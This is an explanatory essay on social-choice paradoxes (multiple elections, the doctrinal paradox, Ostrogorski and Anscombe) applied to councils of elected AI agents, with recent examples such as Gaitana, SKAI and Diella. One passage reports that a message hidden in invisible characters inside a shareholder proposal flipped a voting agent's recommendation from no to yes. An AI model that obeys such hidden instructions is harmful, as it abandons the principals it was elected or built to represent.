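# Why groups of AI agents elected on mixed platforms can reach collective decisions that none of their individual platforms would imply

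## What is an AI agent elected on a platform, and what does its platform imply?

Suppose voters fill all three seats on a town council with AI agents. An AI agent here is a software system, usually a language model with a set of instructions, that votes or bargains for other people. Agent A won its seat by promising to build a tram line and a library and to raise the local tax to pay for them. Agent B promised only the tram and Agent C only the library, and both opposed any tax rise. All three also pledged that the town would never build both projects without raising the tax.

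The council votes on one item at a time. The tram passes with the votes of A and B, the library passes with the votes of A and C, and the tax rise fails because B and C oppose it. The town is now building both without the money to pay for them. All three agents had ruled out this outcome, yet each voted according to its platform on every item.

The votes would add up the same way if people held the three seats. The main difference with AI agents is that somebody writes their instructions down. When a human council produces a mess like this one, people naturally suspect that a member cut a deal or lost their nerve. With agents, one can in principle check every vote against a written programme, and the library can still end up unfunded even if every vote matches.

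### Platforms and mandates

An agent's principals are the people it acts for. In the example, they are the voters who elected it. The agent's platform is the set of positions it has publicly committed to, and its mandate is the instruction to act for its principals in line with that platform.

A platform on yes-or-no issues can be written as a short string of digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the issues are in the order tram, library, tax, then 101 means yes to the tram, no to the library and yes to the tax. Agent A's platform is 111, B's is 100, C's is 010, and the council ended up with 110. Each string is also a package, which is one combination of decisions covering all the issues. Three issues allow eight packages and ten allow 1,024. Where the options exclude one another, as with three possible sites for a hospital, a platform is instead a ranking, such as north first, then centre,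 then south.

A ranking carries much more information than a string. B's string, 100, identifies B's favourite package but doesn't rank the other seven, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. It therefore doesn't show whether B would prefer both projects with the tax (111) or nothing at all (000). One can guess by counting matches, since 000 agrees with B's platform on two issues and 111 on only one, but this treats the issues as equally important and unconnected, and often they are neither. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded by people from the software industry, campaigned for keeping the consumption tax and compensating working families with tax credits and lower social contributions, according to infoLibre's *Del chatbot al escaño* (2026). If that platform is written as 11, a parliament that kept the tax but dropped the compensation (10) would have delivered half of it, yet some of the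 party's voters would surely have preferred to have neither the tax nor the compensation (00).

A platform also leaves out strength of feeling, since a 1 on a matter of principle looks the same as a 1 on a matter of taste, and it leaves out cases that nobody thought of. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who worked through his midterm ballot with the chatbot. He started with the rule that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, in which case he votes for a Democrat or a third party. While deciding on the Senate race, he raised immigration, on which he places himself on the left. Johnson was only taking advice and would cast the vote himself, so he could add the point when it occurred to him. An agent sent to vote on the first rule alone would have had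 no instruction about immigration.

For an agent on a council, the most important omission from a platform is whether the agent may trade votes. Suppose C offers to vote for the tram if B votes for the library. B's platform has a 0 against the library, but that doesn't settle whether B may accept, because B's voters might gladly take a library in exchange for a tram. Only B's mandate can settle it, and the mandate must contain more than "follow the platform" to do so.

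### Delegates and trustees

Political theory distinguishes delegates from trustees by how they handle such gaps. A delegate votes the stated position and, where there is none, abstains or asks the principals. A trustee judges what would serve the principals, and may depart from a stated position when circumstances change. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort. Which role a human politician takes depends partly on temperament, but whoever writes an agent's instructions has to choose one for it.

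Gaitana, an avatar created with AI that appeared on Colombian ballots in 2026, is about as pure a delegate as anyone has proposed. According to El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026), the campaign promised to put every bill and every vote in Congress to an open online consultation first. In string notation, most of that platform is blank, and whoever takes part in the consultation fills it in issue by issue.

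The personal voting agent described in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* is closer to a trustee than a delegate, despite the title. Its builder gave a language model a short political philosophy for company votes (in favour of transparency, wary of concentrated power, against proposals that substitute ideology for evidence) and then a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Those principles arguably conflict here, because a report would increase transparency but the builder regarded the proposal's framing as ideological. The model had to use judgement to weigh one principle against the other, and it recommended voting no, as the builder would have, though this was only one case.

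Neither delegates nor trustees solve the council's problem. A, B and C acted as perfect delegates and approved a library without funding it. A trustee in B's seat could have foreseen the shortfall and voted for the tax, which would have balanced the budget at 111. But B had promised its voters unconditionally that it would not raise taxes, and they would have got A's programme from an agent they elected to oppose it.

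### Three kinds of divergence, and drift

"The result matches nobody's platform" covers several different complaints, and they are not equally serious.

In the mildest case, the collective decision is a new package, meaning that it matches no agent's platform. If three agents with platforms 110, 101 and 011 vote issue by issue, the result is 111, because each issue has two supporters. Each agent gets its way on two of the three issues, which most people would call a compromise. With three agents and ten issues, at least 1,021 of the 1,024 possible packages match no platform, so a new package is by itself weak evidence that anything went wrong.

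A collective decision that breaks a shared commitment is worse, because it violates something in every agent's platform, as in the example of the unfunded projects. The agents must actually have made the commitment. Any three platforms share some pattern, even if only that each is one of those three, so if accidental patterns counted, every new package would break one. The pledge in the example could be broken only because it links several issues. If all three agents had promised the tram outright, a faithful majority could not have voted it down.

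A collective decision is jointly worse when every agent ranks it below another available decision. Suppose three agents have the platforms 100, 010 and 001, each supporting a different project, and they bargain and agree on 111, which approves all three. Each agent's platform matches 111 on one issue but matches 000, which approves none, on two. If the agents rank decisions by the number of matches, all three prefer 000 to 111.

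If each agent ranks its own platform first, a jointly worse outcome is always a new package, and so is any decision that breaks a shared commitment. But a new package need not be jointly worse. The council's 110 differs from each of the three platforms in one position, so if agents rank packages by how many positions match their own platform, no other package would suit all three better. If every agent instead ranks unfunded budgets last, 110 is jointly worse. The published platforms don't include the agents' rankings of other packages, so they can't settle which case applies.

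Drift is an agent's departure from its own platform, and it is separate from divergence. When the builder of the Free Systems agent hid a message in the Microsoft proposal, in characters that the model can read but people cannot see, the agent's recommendation changed from no to yes. This was not a collective effect, because a single agent had stopped following its principal. Drift can also hide divergence. If C had departed from its platform and voted for the tax, the council would have reached 111, a funded budget identical to A's programme, and an observer who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. The only way to tell drift from divergence is to compare each agent's votes with its platform one by one. Even then, vote trading is a borderline case, because whether a vote against one's own position in exchange for something better is drift or faithful service depends on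 whether the agent's mandate permits such trades.

### The digital representative

The 2023 paper *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* formally defines what it means for an agent to represent someone properly. It treats collective decision-making as a series of interactions between a group of participants and a decision mechanism, which is any procedure that turns their behaviour into an outcome. Digital representation then means simulating a participant's behaviour so that the mechanism yields an equivalent outcome.

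Let *f* be the mechanism, *b* what a given person would do in the meeting, *a* what the person's agent does, and *x* and *y* the behaviour of the other two members. The agent represents the person if *f*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = *f*(*b*, *x*, *y*). A strict reading requires this for every possible *x* and *y*, while a loose one requires it only for the *x* and *y* that actually occur, which can make the test very easy to pass. If the other two members always vote together, the third agent passes the loose test even if it votes at random, because its vote never changes a majority.

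Under the strict reading, perfect representation would still produce the unfunded library. If three people with the views of A, B and C held the three seats and voted as the agents did, they would get 110. Replacing one of them with a perfect digital representative would, by definition, leave the outcome the same, and so would replacing the other two. Better agents can therefore correct drift, but there is no reason to expect them to help with anything else.

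The definition also fits an elected agent only loosely. It requires the agent to match a single person, but an elected agent has thousands of principals who would not all vote alike, so no single *b* exists for them. The platform substitutes for *b*, and how well it does so depends on the election. The paper reports that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on examples) to act as a digital representative is feasible, in a case study where people with diverse views look for a consensus.

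### What exists in late 2026

No known public body is made up of elected AI agents. The council of A, B and C is hypothetical, and every attempt so far to seat even one such agent has faced legal obstacles.

Gaitana, an AI avatar, came closest to being tested in an election. It ran on 8 March 2026 for the Indigenous seat in Colombia's Senate and for a seat in the House of Representatives, and won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat, according to The Bogotá Post's *‘Gaitana IA’*. The legal candidates were people because an avatar cannot hold a seat in Congress, and La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026) notes that Gaitana's Senate votes counted for its creator, the engineer Carlos Redondo. In Britain's 2024 general election, AI Steve was likewise the avatar of a businessman, Steve Endacott. In Wyoming, Victor Miller tried to put a bot called Vic on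 the 2026 primary ballot for the US Senate, but the state maintains that a candidate must be a human being. Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed his case without prejudice on 22 September, so he can file again.

Parties built around AI have had mixed success. Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, centred on a chatbot called Leader Lars and drew its policies from Danish fringe parties going back to 1970, so its platform was a blend of other parties' platforms. It never stood in an election. Japan's Team Mirai won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026, according to infoLibre, but people hold those seats, and the party uses AI tools to summarise bills and gather opinions.

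Two governments have gone further by appointing AI systems rather than electing them. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a neural network called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board in October 2025. By early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings and, like the other directors, had voted in favour on practically every question, an official of the fund said in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Votes this close to unanimous don't test anything discussed here. The country's financial regulator has since told a shareholders' association that only a natural person may sit on a board, according to ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court left in force the decrees behind Diella, the country's "virtual minister". The court classed Diella as a tool for processing procurement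 data, with no legal personality and no place in the cabinet, according to the summary of its full reasoning in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court also held that the use of AI cannot transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports.

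Delegated voting involves the most money in company votes. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing the human firms that advise it on shareholder votes with an AI system, Proxy IQ, for $7 trillion of client assets. Free Systems built an imitation by writing the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant advisory firms, into a model's instructions. The imitation agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, though small changes to the wording of the instructions changed that figure noticeably. Whoever writes the instructions is in effect writing the platform, which the shareholders may never see.

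Public votes have nothing comparable yet. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who launched Free Systems, has suggested a "digital twin" that would share a voter's values and watch school boards and city councils for them; Gilson (2026) interviewed him about it in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. Stanford researchers have also run a simulated legislature of AI agents, which is mainly relevant to vote trading. MIT Media Lab's *Designing a Fair Curb-Use Policy* records a round on an experimental voting site in which language models alone decided how a fictional city should allocate its kerb space. The software asked two models eight times each. GPT 5.6 Luna picked stricter enforcement of mostly free parking six times and demand-based fees twice. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the fees six times and rotating time zones twice. The two leading options tied on the displayed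 score, and the site declared the fees the winner. Neither model had a platform or an electorate, and each model's answer varied when the question was repeated, so it is hard to say what a faithful vote would have been.

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution stating that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is non-binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, has also told members that they must remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions, whatever software helps with the amendments, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament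 President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

It is unclear how much that principle would help the town with the tram and the library. If a responsible human stood behind each of the three agents and signed off on every vote, all three humans could truthfully report that the votes matched the programme. To catch the unfunded budget, somebody would need responsibility for the whole package and the power to send it back.

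## How can majority votes on separate issues produce a programme no agent stood on?

Suppose every agent votes exactly as its platform requires, without drift. The three agents with the platforms 110, 101 and 011 still approve all three projects by majority vote. Agents 110 and 101 form the majority for the first project, 110 and 011 for the second, and 101 and 011 for the third. No agent belongs to all three majorities, so the group adopts the package 111, which matches no agent's platform.

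*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gave the effect its usual name. The paradox occurs when the package that wins issue by issue comes last, or ties for last, in a count of votes for whole packages. This definition is a little broader than "nobody stood on it", because it also covers some winners that do have supporters. An earlier version by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker has an example with thirteen voters, the smallest number for which the winner can be the only package with no votes. The voters fill three American offices (president, senator and representative), each with a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R). Three voters choose DDD, three RDR and three RRD. DDR, DRD, DRR and RRR get one voter each, and nobody chooses RDD. When the votes are counted office by office, the Republican wins the presidency 7 to 6 and the Democrats win the other two offices by the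 same margin, so the winning package is RDD.

With four issues, the result can be the exact opposite of the most popular platform. The smallest such example that Brams and colleagues give, written here as strings, has eleven voters: two each for 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and three for 0000. Every issue passes by 6 to 5, so the result is 1111, and the three voters who opposed everything lose every vote even though they are the largest bloc.

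Scarsini (1998) showed in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that packages close to the winner may also have no supporters. For example, if five agents each back three of five projects, voting 11100, 01110, 00111, 10011 and 11001, then each project has three supporters and the result is 11111. Every agent opposed two projects, so none voted for 11111 or for any package that differs from it by only one project.

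Even when no agent stood on the winning programme, the average agent must agree with it on more than half of the issues, because more than half of the agents are on the winning side of each issue. Brams and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if a package gains a point for every issue on which it matches a voter and loses a point for every mismatch, the issue-by-issue winner always has the highest total over all voters. Among the agents 110, 101 and 011, the package 111 has six matches and three mismatches, for a total of three points, while each agent's own platform has five matches and four mismatches, for a total of one.

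So if agents care about the issues separately and equally, a new package is the best compromise, and calling it a paradox is a bit unfair. Brams and colleagues are less comfortable with it. They call a voter's support for a package coherent if the voter chose that whole package and incoherent if the voter only leaned towards it, and 111 wins on incoherent support alone. Whether that matters depends on preferences that the strings leave out. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, mentions work by Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou in which the winning combination would lose a head-to-head vote against every other combination. The same would be true of 111 if all three agents liked their two chosen projects but ranked 111 last because they dreaded the disruption of building three at once.

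### How often it happens

Suppose three agents each choose a position on each of *m* issues by flipping a fair coin, with all flips independent. On any one issue, the eight possible vote patterns are equally likely. The agents are unanimous in two of these patterns, and each agent is outvoted by the other two in two patterns. So the chance of a unanimous vote is 1/4, and each agent has a 1/4 chance of being outvoted.

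With three agents, the result matches an agent's platform only if that agent is never outvoted. To produce a programme no agent stood on, each agent must therefore be outvoted at least once. Only one agent can be outvoted on each issue, so this is impossible with two issues. With three issues, each agent must be outvoted exactly once, which happens in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or 9.4%.

For any number of issues, the chance that a particular agent never loses alone is (3/4)^m. The chance that two particular agents both escape is (1/2)^m, and the chance that all three do is (1/4)^m. Adding the three single chances counts some cases twice, so one subtracts the pairs and adds back the triple. The chance that the result matches at least one platform is 3(3/4)^m − 3(1/2)^m + (1/4)^m, and the chance of a new package is

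1 − 3(3/4)^m + 3(1/2)^m − (1/4)^m.

The chance of a package no agent stood on is 38% for five issues and 83% for ten. Adding a few agents doesn't lower it. With five agents and ten issues, the chance is at least 88%, because each agent has only about a 2.4% chance of being on the winning side of all ten votes. The chance falls again only when there are so many agents that their platforms cover most of the possible packages.

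An agent that promises more buses probably also promises more cycle lanes, and such correlations between positions can make programmes that no agent stood on much rarer. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a pattern that rules them out. Suppose the agents can be lined up from left to right so that, on every issue, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of agents is odd, the middle agent is in the majority on every issue, so the result is its platform. For example, the platforms 111, 110 and 100 line up in this way, and issue-by-issue voting gives 110.

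Real electorates fall between the coin flips and the perfect line. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter was on the county's winning side on all 28. This result is the best-known fact about the paradox, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions can be answered in about 268 million ways, and the voters would have covered less than 1% of them even if every ballot had been different. The ballots were also far from random. The most common choice was to abstain on everything (1.75%), followed by voting no on everything (1.72%).

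Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot give a clearer example, since they allow only eight combinations of votes. The county approved the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three.

With only two issues, at least one voter always supports both winning positions, but such voters may be few. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. According to Brams and colleagues, only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% backed NAFTA alone and 32% the budget alone. The budget passed entirely on Democratic votes. NAFTA needed Republicans, 75% of whom supported it, compared with 40% of Democrats.

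### When one decision depends on another

So far, any combination of decisions has been workable. Grandi points out that a small change can make some combinations unworkable. If the budget covers only two of the three projects in the opening example, the platforms 110, 101 and 011 are all affordable, but the same votes still produce 111, a compromise the town cannot carry out.

The unfunded library was one such case. In a neighbouring town, the elected agents' platforms are the same three strings, but the issues are, in order, a clinic, a tram and a tax rise. The clinic and the tram together require the tax rise, and all three platforms satisfy this consistency condition.

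| | Clinic | Tram | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The condition rules out only one of the eight packages, 110, and that is the one the council adopts. It still has the highest total of matches with the platforms, six out of nine, so the argument that made 111 a fair compromise on unlinked issues now recommends the one package that every agent ruled out. (One could instead look for the nearest package that satisfies the condition, but A's, B's and C's platforms tie with five matches each.)

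For three agents, this is also the only combination of platforms that breaks the condition. If the result is 110 and no agent stands on 110, each agent must be outvoted on a different one of the three issues, which leaves 010, 100 and 111. If all seven permitted platforms were equally likely for each agent, the council would break the condition in only 6 of 343 cases, or 1.7%. The actual rate could be higher, because candidates don't choose their platforms at random. Platforms B and C each promise one popular project and no new tax, and voters could plausibly elect agents who offer that.

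### The same pattern in a courtroom

Legal scholars found this pattern in appeal courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. They argued that a panel will be consistent from case to case if each of its judges is, but that coherence, the way the parts of a body of law fit together, carries over less easily from the judges to the court.

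The standard example concerns a breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it. Another thinks the contract was invalid, but that the defendant's conduct would have broken it had it been valid. The third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. In the order contract, breach, liability, their views are 100, 010 and 111, the same three strings as on the council. Majorities find that the contract was valid and that there was a breach, but a majority also finds that the defendant is not liable.

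Kornhauser and Sager (2004) recall naming this quirk of multi-judge courts the "doctrinal paradox". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called the general version the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that must give connected answers to connected questions. Their examples include promotion committees, trusts that carry out a trustee's instructions, and governments more or less bound to a party programme. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add combining the inputs of several AI agents.

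Kornhauser and Sager distinguish a preference, about which two people can disagree without either being wrong, from a judgment, which is put forward as correct. A court deciding whether a contract was valid is making a judgment. A council voting on whether to build a clinic is mostly expressing preferences, but the claim that the town can't afford a clinic and a tram without a tax rise is a judgment about its accounts. Agents A, B and C all accept that judgment but have different preferences, and majority voting on those preferences produces a programme that contradicts it.

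### Which conditions survive a majority vote

Grandi gives an exact test for whether this can happen. The first step is to write the condition as a set of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a yes or a no on one issue. For example, "If the town builds the tram, it must raise the tax" becomes "no tram, or a tax rise", which has two parts. "The clinic and the tram together require the tax rise" becomes "no clinic, or no tram, or a tax rise", which has three.

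According to the theorem, which Grandi first published with Ulle Endriss in 2013, majority voting by an odd number of agents always preserves a condition that can be written using only clauses of one or two parts. For any other condition, some combination of permitted platforms will produce a majority result that breaks it.

If every platform satisfies a clause with one or two parts, the programme chosen by majority votes satisfies it too. Suppose every platform satisfies "no tram, or a tax rise", but the council builds the tram without raising the tax. Then more than half of the agents voted for the tram and more than half voted against the tax rise. These two majorities must share at least one agent, whose platform includes the tram without the tax rise. This contradicts the assumption that every platform satisfies the clause. A one-part clause such as "build the clinic" holds because every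 agent votes for it. If a condition consists of several such clauses, the same argument works for each of them.

The argument fails for three parts because three majorities need not have a member in common. In the clinic case, A and B vote for the clinic, A and C vote for the tram, and B and C vote against the tax. Any two of these majorities share an agent, but no agent is in all three.

Grandi's proof that every other condition is vulnerable generalises the clinic case. If short clauses can't express the condition, some combination of positions on three or more issues is forbidden but becomes permissible when any one of them is dropped. Three agents can therefore each hold this combination with one position reversed, a different one for each agent, and fill in the remaining issues so that their platforms are permissible. At least two agents then support each position in the forbidden combination,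 so the majority adopts all of it. Repeating the three platforms in rotation extends the result to a larger council.

A small change in a pledge can determine whether majority votes can break it even when every agent supports it. Suppose there are three possible projects. "Build at most one" is safe because it consists of three two-part clauses (not both the first and the second, and so on for the other pairs). "Build at most two" is vulnerable because it needs a three-part clause (not all three). Rankings also depend on a three-part clause, since anyone who prefers north to centre and centre to south must also prefer north to south. Majorities can therefore prefer options in a circle, which matters most when somebody controls the order of votes.

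A stricter pledge, such as "no clinic without the tax rise, and no tram without it either", would protect the town if all the agents took it. Each clause links only two issues, so majority votes among agents who all keep the pledge cannot break it. But B and C could not take it without giving up their platforms, since each of them promised a project and no tax rise. Voters who wanted a clinic and no new tax would then need another candidate.

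The theorem also requires an odd number of agents. Suppose four agents have all made the two-part pledge to build the clinic or the tram. Two stand for the clinic alone and two for the tram alone. If a tied vote counts as a rejection, both projects fail 2 to 2, and the council breaks the pledge even though every member voted in line with it.

### Why a different voting rule does not solve the problem

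Having the agents vote on amounts instead of yes or no may not solve the problem. Suppose A proposes spending 4 million on the clinic and 4 million on the tram and raising 8 million, while B and C each propose funding a different one of these projects and raising 4 million to pay for it. If the council takes the middle figure on each item, it will spend 8 million and raise 4 million. Taking the average would balance the budget, because each agent's proposal balances, but the town would then spend about 2.7 million on each of two projects that cost 4 million.

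Averaging can also give inconsistent results when one figure must equal the product of others. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The middle estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The average estimates of output per worker and the number of workers imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

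List and Pettit asked whether any procedure at all could do better, at least for yes-or-no questions. They assume a group of two or more members and a set of issues that includes two independent questions, the combined question "both?", and the negations of these. Each member has a view on every issue, never accepts both a claim and its negation, and accepts whatever follows logically from its views. The group's own views should meet the same standards. They then place three requirements on the procedure:

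- It must work for every possible combination of such members (universal domain).
- It must give the same result if members swap views with one another, so that nobody's vote has special weight (anonymity).
- It must decide every issue in the same way, looking only at which members accept the claim in question (systematicity).

They prove that no procedure satisfies all of these conditions. The council is an example if its agents also agree that the tax should rise if and only if the town builds both projects. Two agents support the clinic, two support the tram, and two support the claim that the tax should not rise. The procedure may not consider who the supporters are or which issue they are voting on, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the town builds both projects without raising the tax, which breaks the agreed rule. If it rejects them, the town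 must raise the tax, because the procedure has to decide either for or against a rise. But it has also rejected both projects, so the tax rise breaks the rule too.

This argument does not depend on majority rule. It applies equally to a two-thirds rule, or to a rule under which the minority wins. Later work has shown that dropping anonymity does not help much either. If the links between issues are strong enough, other natural requirements leave only dictatorship, in which one fixed member's views always become the group's. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) recounts this result and shows that it can hold even if the members vote only on what must or may be true and never on plain facts.

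Systematicity is the questionable assumption, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A real council has no particular reason to treat a tax rise the same way as a tram. If it gives up systematicity, it can let its decisions on some issues settle the others, which removes the contradiction.

### Voting on premises and voting on conclusions

A court can reach its verdict in two ways. In premise-based voting, the judges vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the verdict follows from the answers. The judges answer yes to each question by 2 to 1, so the defendant is liable. In conclusion-based voting, each judge works out a verdict privately and the court counts only the verdicts. Two of the three judges reject liability, so the defendant is not liable. The judges hold the same opinions in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of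 the procedure.

Under premise-based voting, the council would vote on the clinic and the tram and let the tax follow. Both projects pass, the tax rises, and the town gets 111. Under conclusion-based voting, the council would vote only on the tax. It fails, so the town can't have both projects, but the vote doesn't settle which one to give up. A court can leave that kind of question open, because the defendant can go home even if the judges disagree about the reason, but a council has to decide which projects to build.

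It could close the gap by treating the tax as a premise and voting on one of the projects as well. But the law tells a court which questions are the premises, and nothing tells a council. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which questions should come first. On the clinic council, a great deal depends on the choice:

| Issues the council votes on first | Result of those votes | What the condition then requires | Package |
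|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and tram | Both pass | The tax rises | 111, A's platform |
| Clinic and tax | Clinic passes, tax fails | No tram | 100, B's platform |
| Tram and tax | Tram passes, tax fails | No clinic | 010, C's platform |

Each choice of premises produces a consistent package that matches one agent's entire programme. No agent has a neutral reason to prefer one choice to another, and an agent that follows its mandate should argue for the choice that produces its own programme.

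Premise-based voting has a worse fault, which is that it can commit a group to a decision every member opposes. List and Pettit illustrate this with three employees of an employee-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these premises and doubts a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise passes by 2 to 1, so a premise-based vote commits them to giving up the money. If three AI agents had promised their voters never to accept that sacrifice, a procedure meant to keep the group consistent would have led them to break a promise they all shared, which a majority vote on the sacrifice itself could never have done.

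In a 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager concluded that neither method is always better, and that a court facing the paradox should decide deliberately which one to use. It can do so only if somebody notices the paradox. On a court, all the questions arise in the same case, but a council may take months to vote on its whole programme. List and Pettit imagine a party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes, decides in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. By then the earlier decisions have become premises, although nobody chose them for that purpose. If the party's members keep voting without regard to what has already passed, they may well reject the cuts. The clinic council could reach 110 in the same way, one issue at a time, without ever voting on the whole package.

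## Why can elected agents decide against the majority of the voters who chose them?

In the councils discussed so far, the problem came from combining several agents' votes. A town with only one elected agent can still get decisions that most of its voters oppose, because voters choose a whole platform while the town decides each issue separately.

Suppose five voters elect one agent to decide whether to build a swimming pool, a park and a bus line. Agent D's platform is to build all three (111), and Agent E's is to build none (000). Each voter picks the agent whose platform matches their views on more issues.

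| Voter | Pool | Park | Bus line | Matches with D (111) | Matches with E (000) | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | E |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | E |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | E |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | D |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | D |

Agent E wins by 3 to 2 and keeps its promise to build nothing, even though three of the five voters want the pool, three want the park and three want the bus line. This happens without any drift, and every voter chooses the closer candidate.

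This is Ostrogorski's paradox, which Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named in 1976 after Moisey Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who published a study of political parties in 1902. According to Grandi, they presented it as a dilemma between a direct and a representative procedure that seem equally desirable. Here the direct procedure gives 111 and the representative one gives 000. An agent like Gaitana, whose campaign promised an online consultation before every vote, would in effect have followed the direct procedure and built all three.

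The voters might not have supported 111 as a whole. Suppose they hold a final vote on it, and each voter supports it only if it matches their views on most of the issues. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each get one decision they wanted and two they didn't, so 111 loses by 3 to 2. This is an example of Anscombe's paradox, described by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side of most decisions even though the majority wins every one.

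Adding a third candidate would not settle the matter, because each candidate could still lose to one of the others. Suppose Agent F stands on 110. E and F agree about the bus line, so voters compare them only on the pool and the park. Voters 4 and 5 choose F, voter 3 chooses E, and voters 1 and 2 abstain because they agree with both equally, so F beats E by 2 to 1. D and F differ only on the bus line, and D beats F by 3 to 2. But E beats D.

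*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows why every platform can be beaten in such a case. A platform that takes the minority side on any issue loses to a rival that copies it but switches that one position, so only the platform that takes the majority side on every issue could be unbeatable. When that platform also loses to another, as 111 loses to 000, the winner depends on which candidates stand.

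### Agents elected by district

Agent D lost even though its platform matched the voters' views nine times and E's matched them only six times. Voters 4 and 5 agreed with D about everything, but they still had only one vote each. E's three supporters agreed with it just enough to choose it.

Districts can waste support in the same way. Suppose there are three districts of three voters, and each elects an agent that votes as most of its voters wish. A motion has two supporters in the first district, two in the second and none in the third. The agents pass it by 2 to 1, though only four of the nine voters want it. With more and larger districts, the share of voters needed can fall to just over a quarter. With 101 districts of 101 voters, for example, a motion can pass with 51 supporters in each of 51 districts, or 2,601 of the 10,201 voters.

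The two effects can also combine. If every district had voters like the five in the table, each would elect an agent like E. The chamber would then reject all three projects unanimously, although 60% of the voters wanted each one.

*The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) lists real cases in which the side with fewer votes won more seats or more Electoral College votes. These cases include the American presidential elections of 1876, 1888 and 2000 and the British elections of 1951 and February 1974. The American election of 2016 is a more recent example. In the 2001 local elections around Caen, in Normandy, the left won 54% of the vote and 13 of the 18 towns but only 26 of the 70 seats on the joint council. The city of Caen alone had 26 seats, and the right won all of them.

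If three districts have three voters each, and each district is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three supporters, the chamber contradicts the voters in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4%. Feix and colleagues calculate that this rises to 12.5% when the districts are large, and to 16.2% if each voter instead decides by flipping a coin. With more districts, the chance quickly approaches 20% if the electorate is evenly divided, but falls if one side has a clear overall lead. All of these figures assume two sides and districts of equal size, which the Caen council didn't have.

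### When the majority platform is safe

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, gave a condition that rules out Anscombe's paradox. If the share of voters on the majority side of each issue, averaged over all the issues, is at least three quarters, the issue-by-issue majority cannot lose to its opposite.

The proof only requires counting matches. For 111 to lose to 000, more voters must oppose 111 than support it. The opponents agree with it on less than half of the issues. Even if all the supporters agree with it on everything, the average agreement must be below the midpoint between a half and one, which is three quarters. In the table the average is 60%, so the rule gives no protection. (With three issues, an average of two thirds would already be enough, because an opponent of 111 can agree with it on at most one.)

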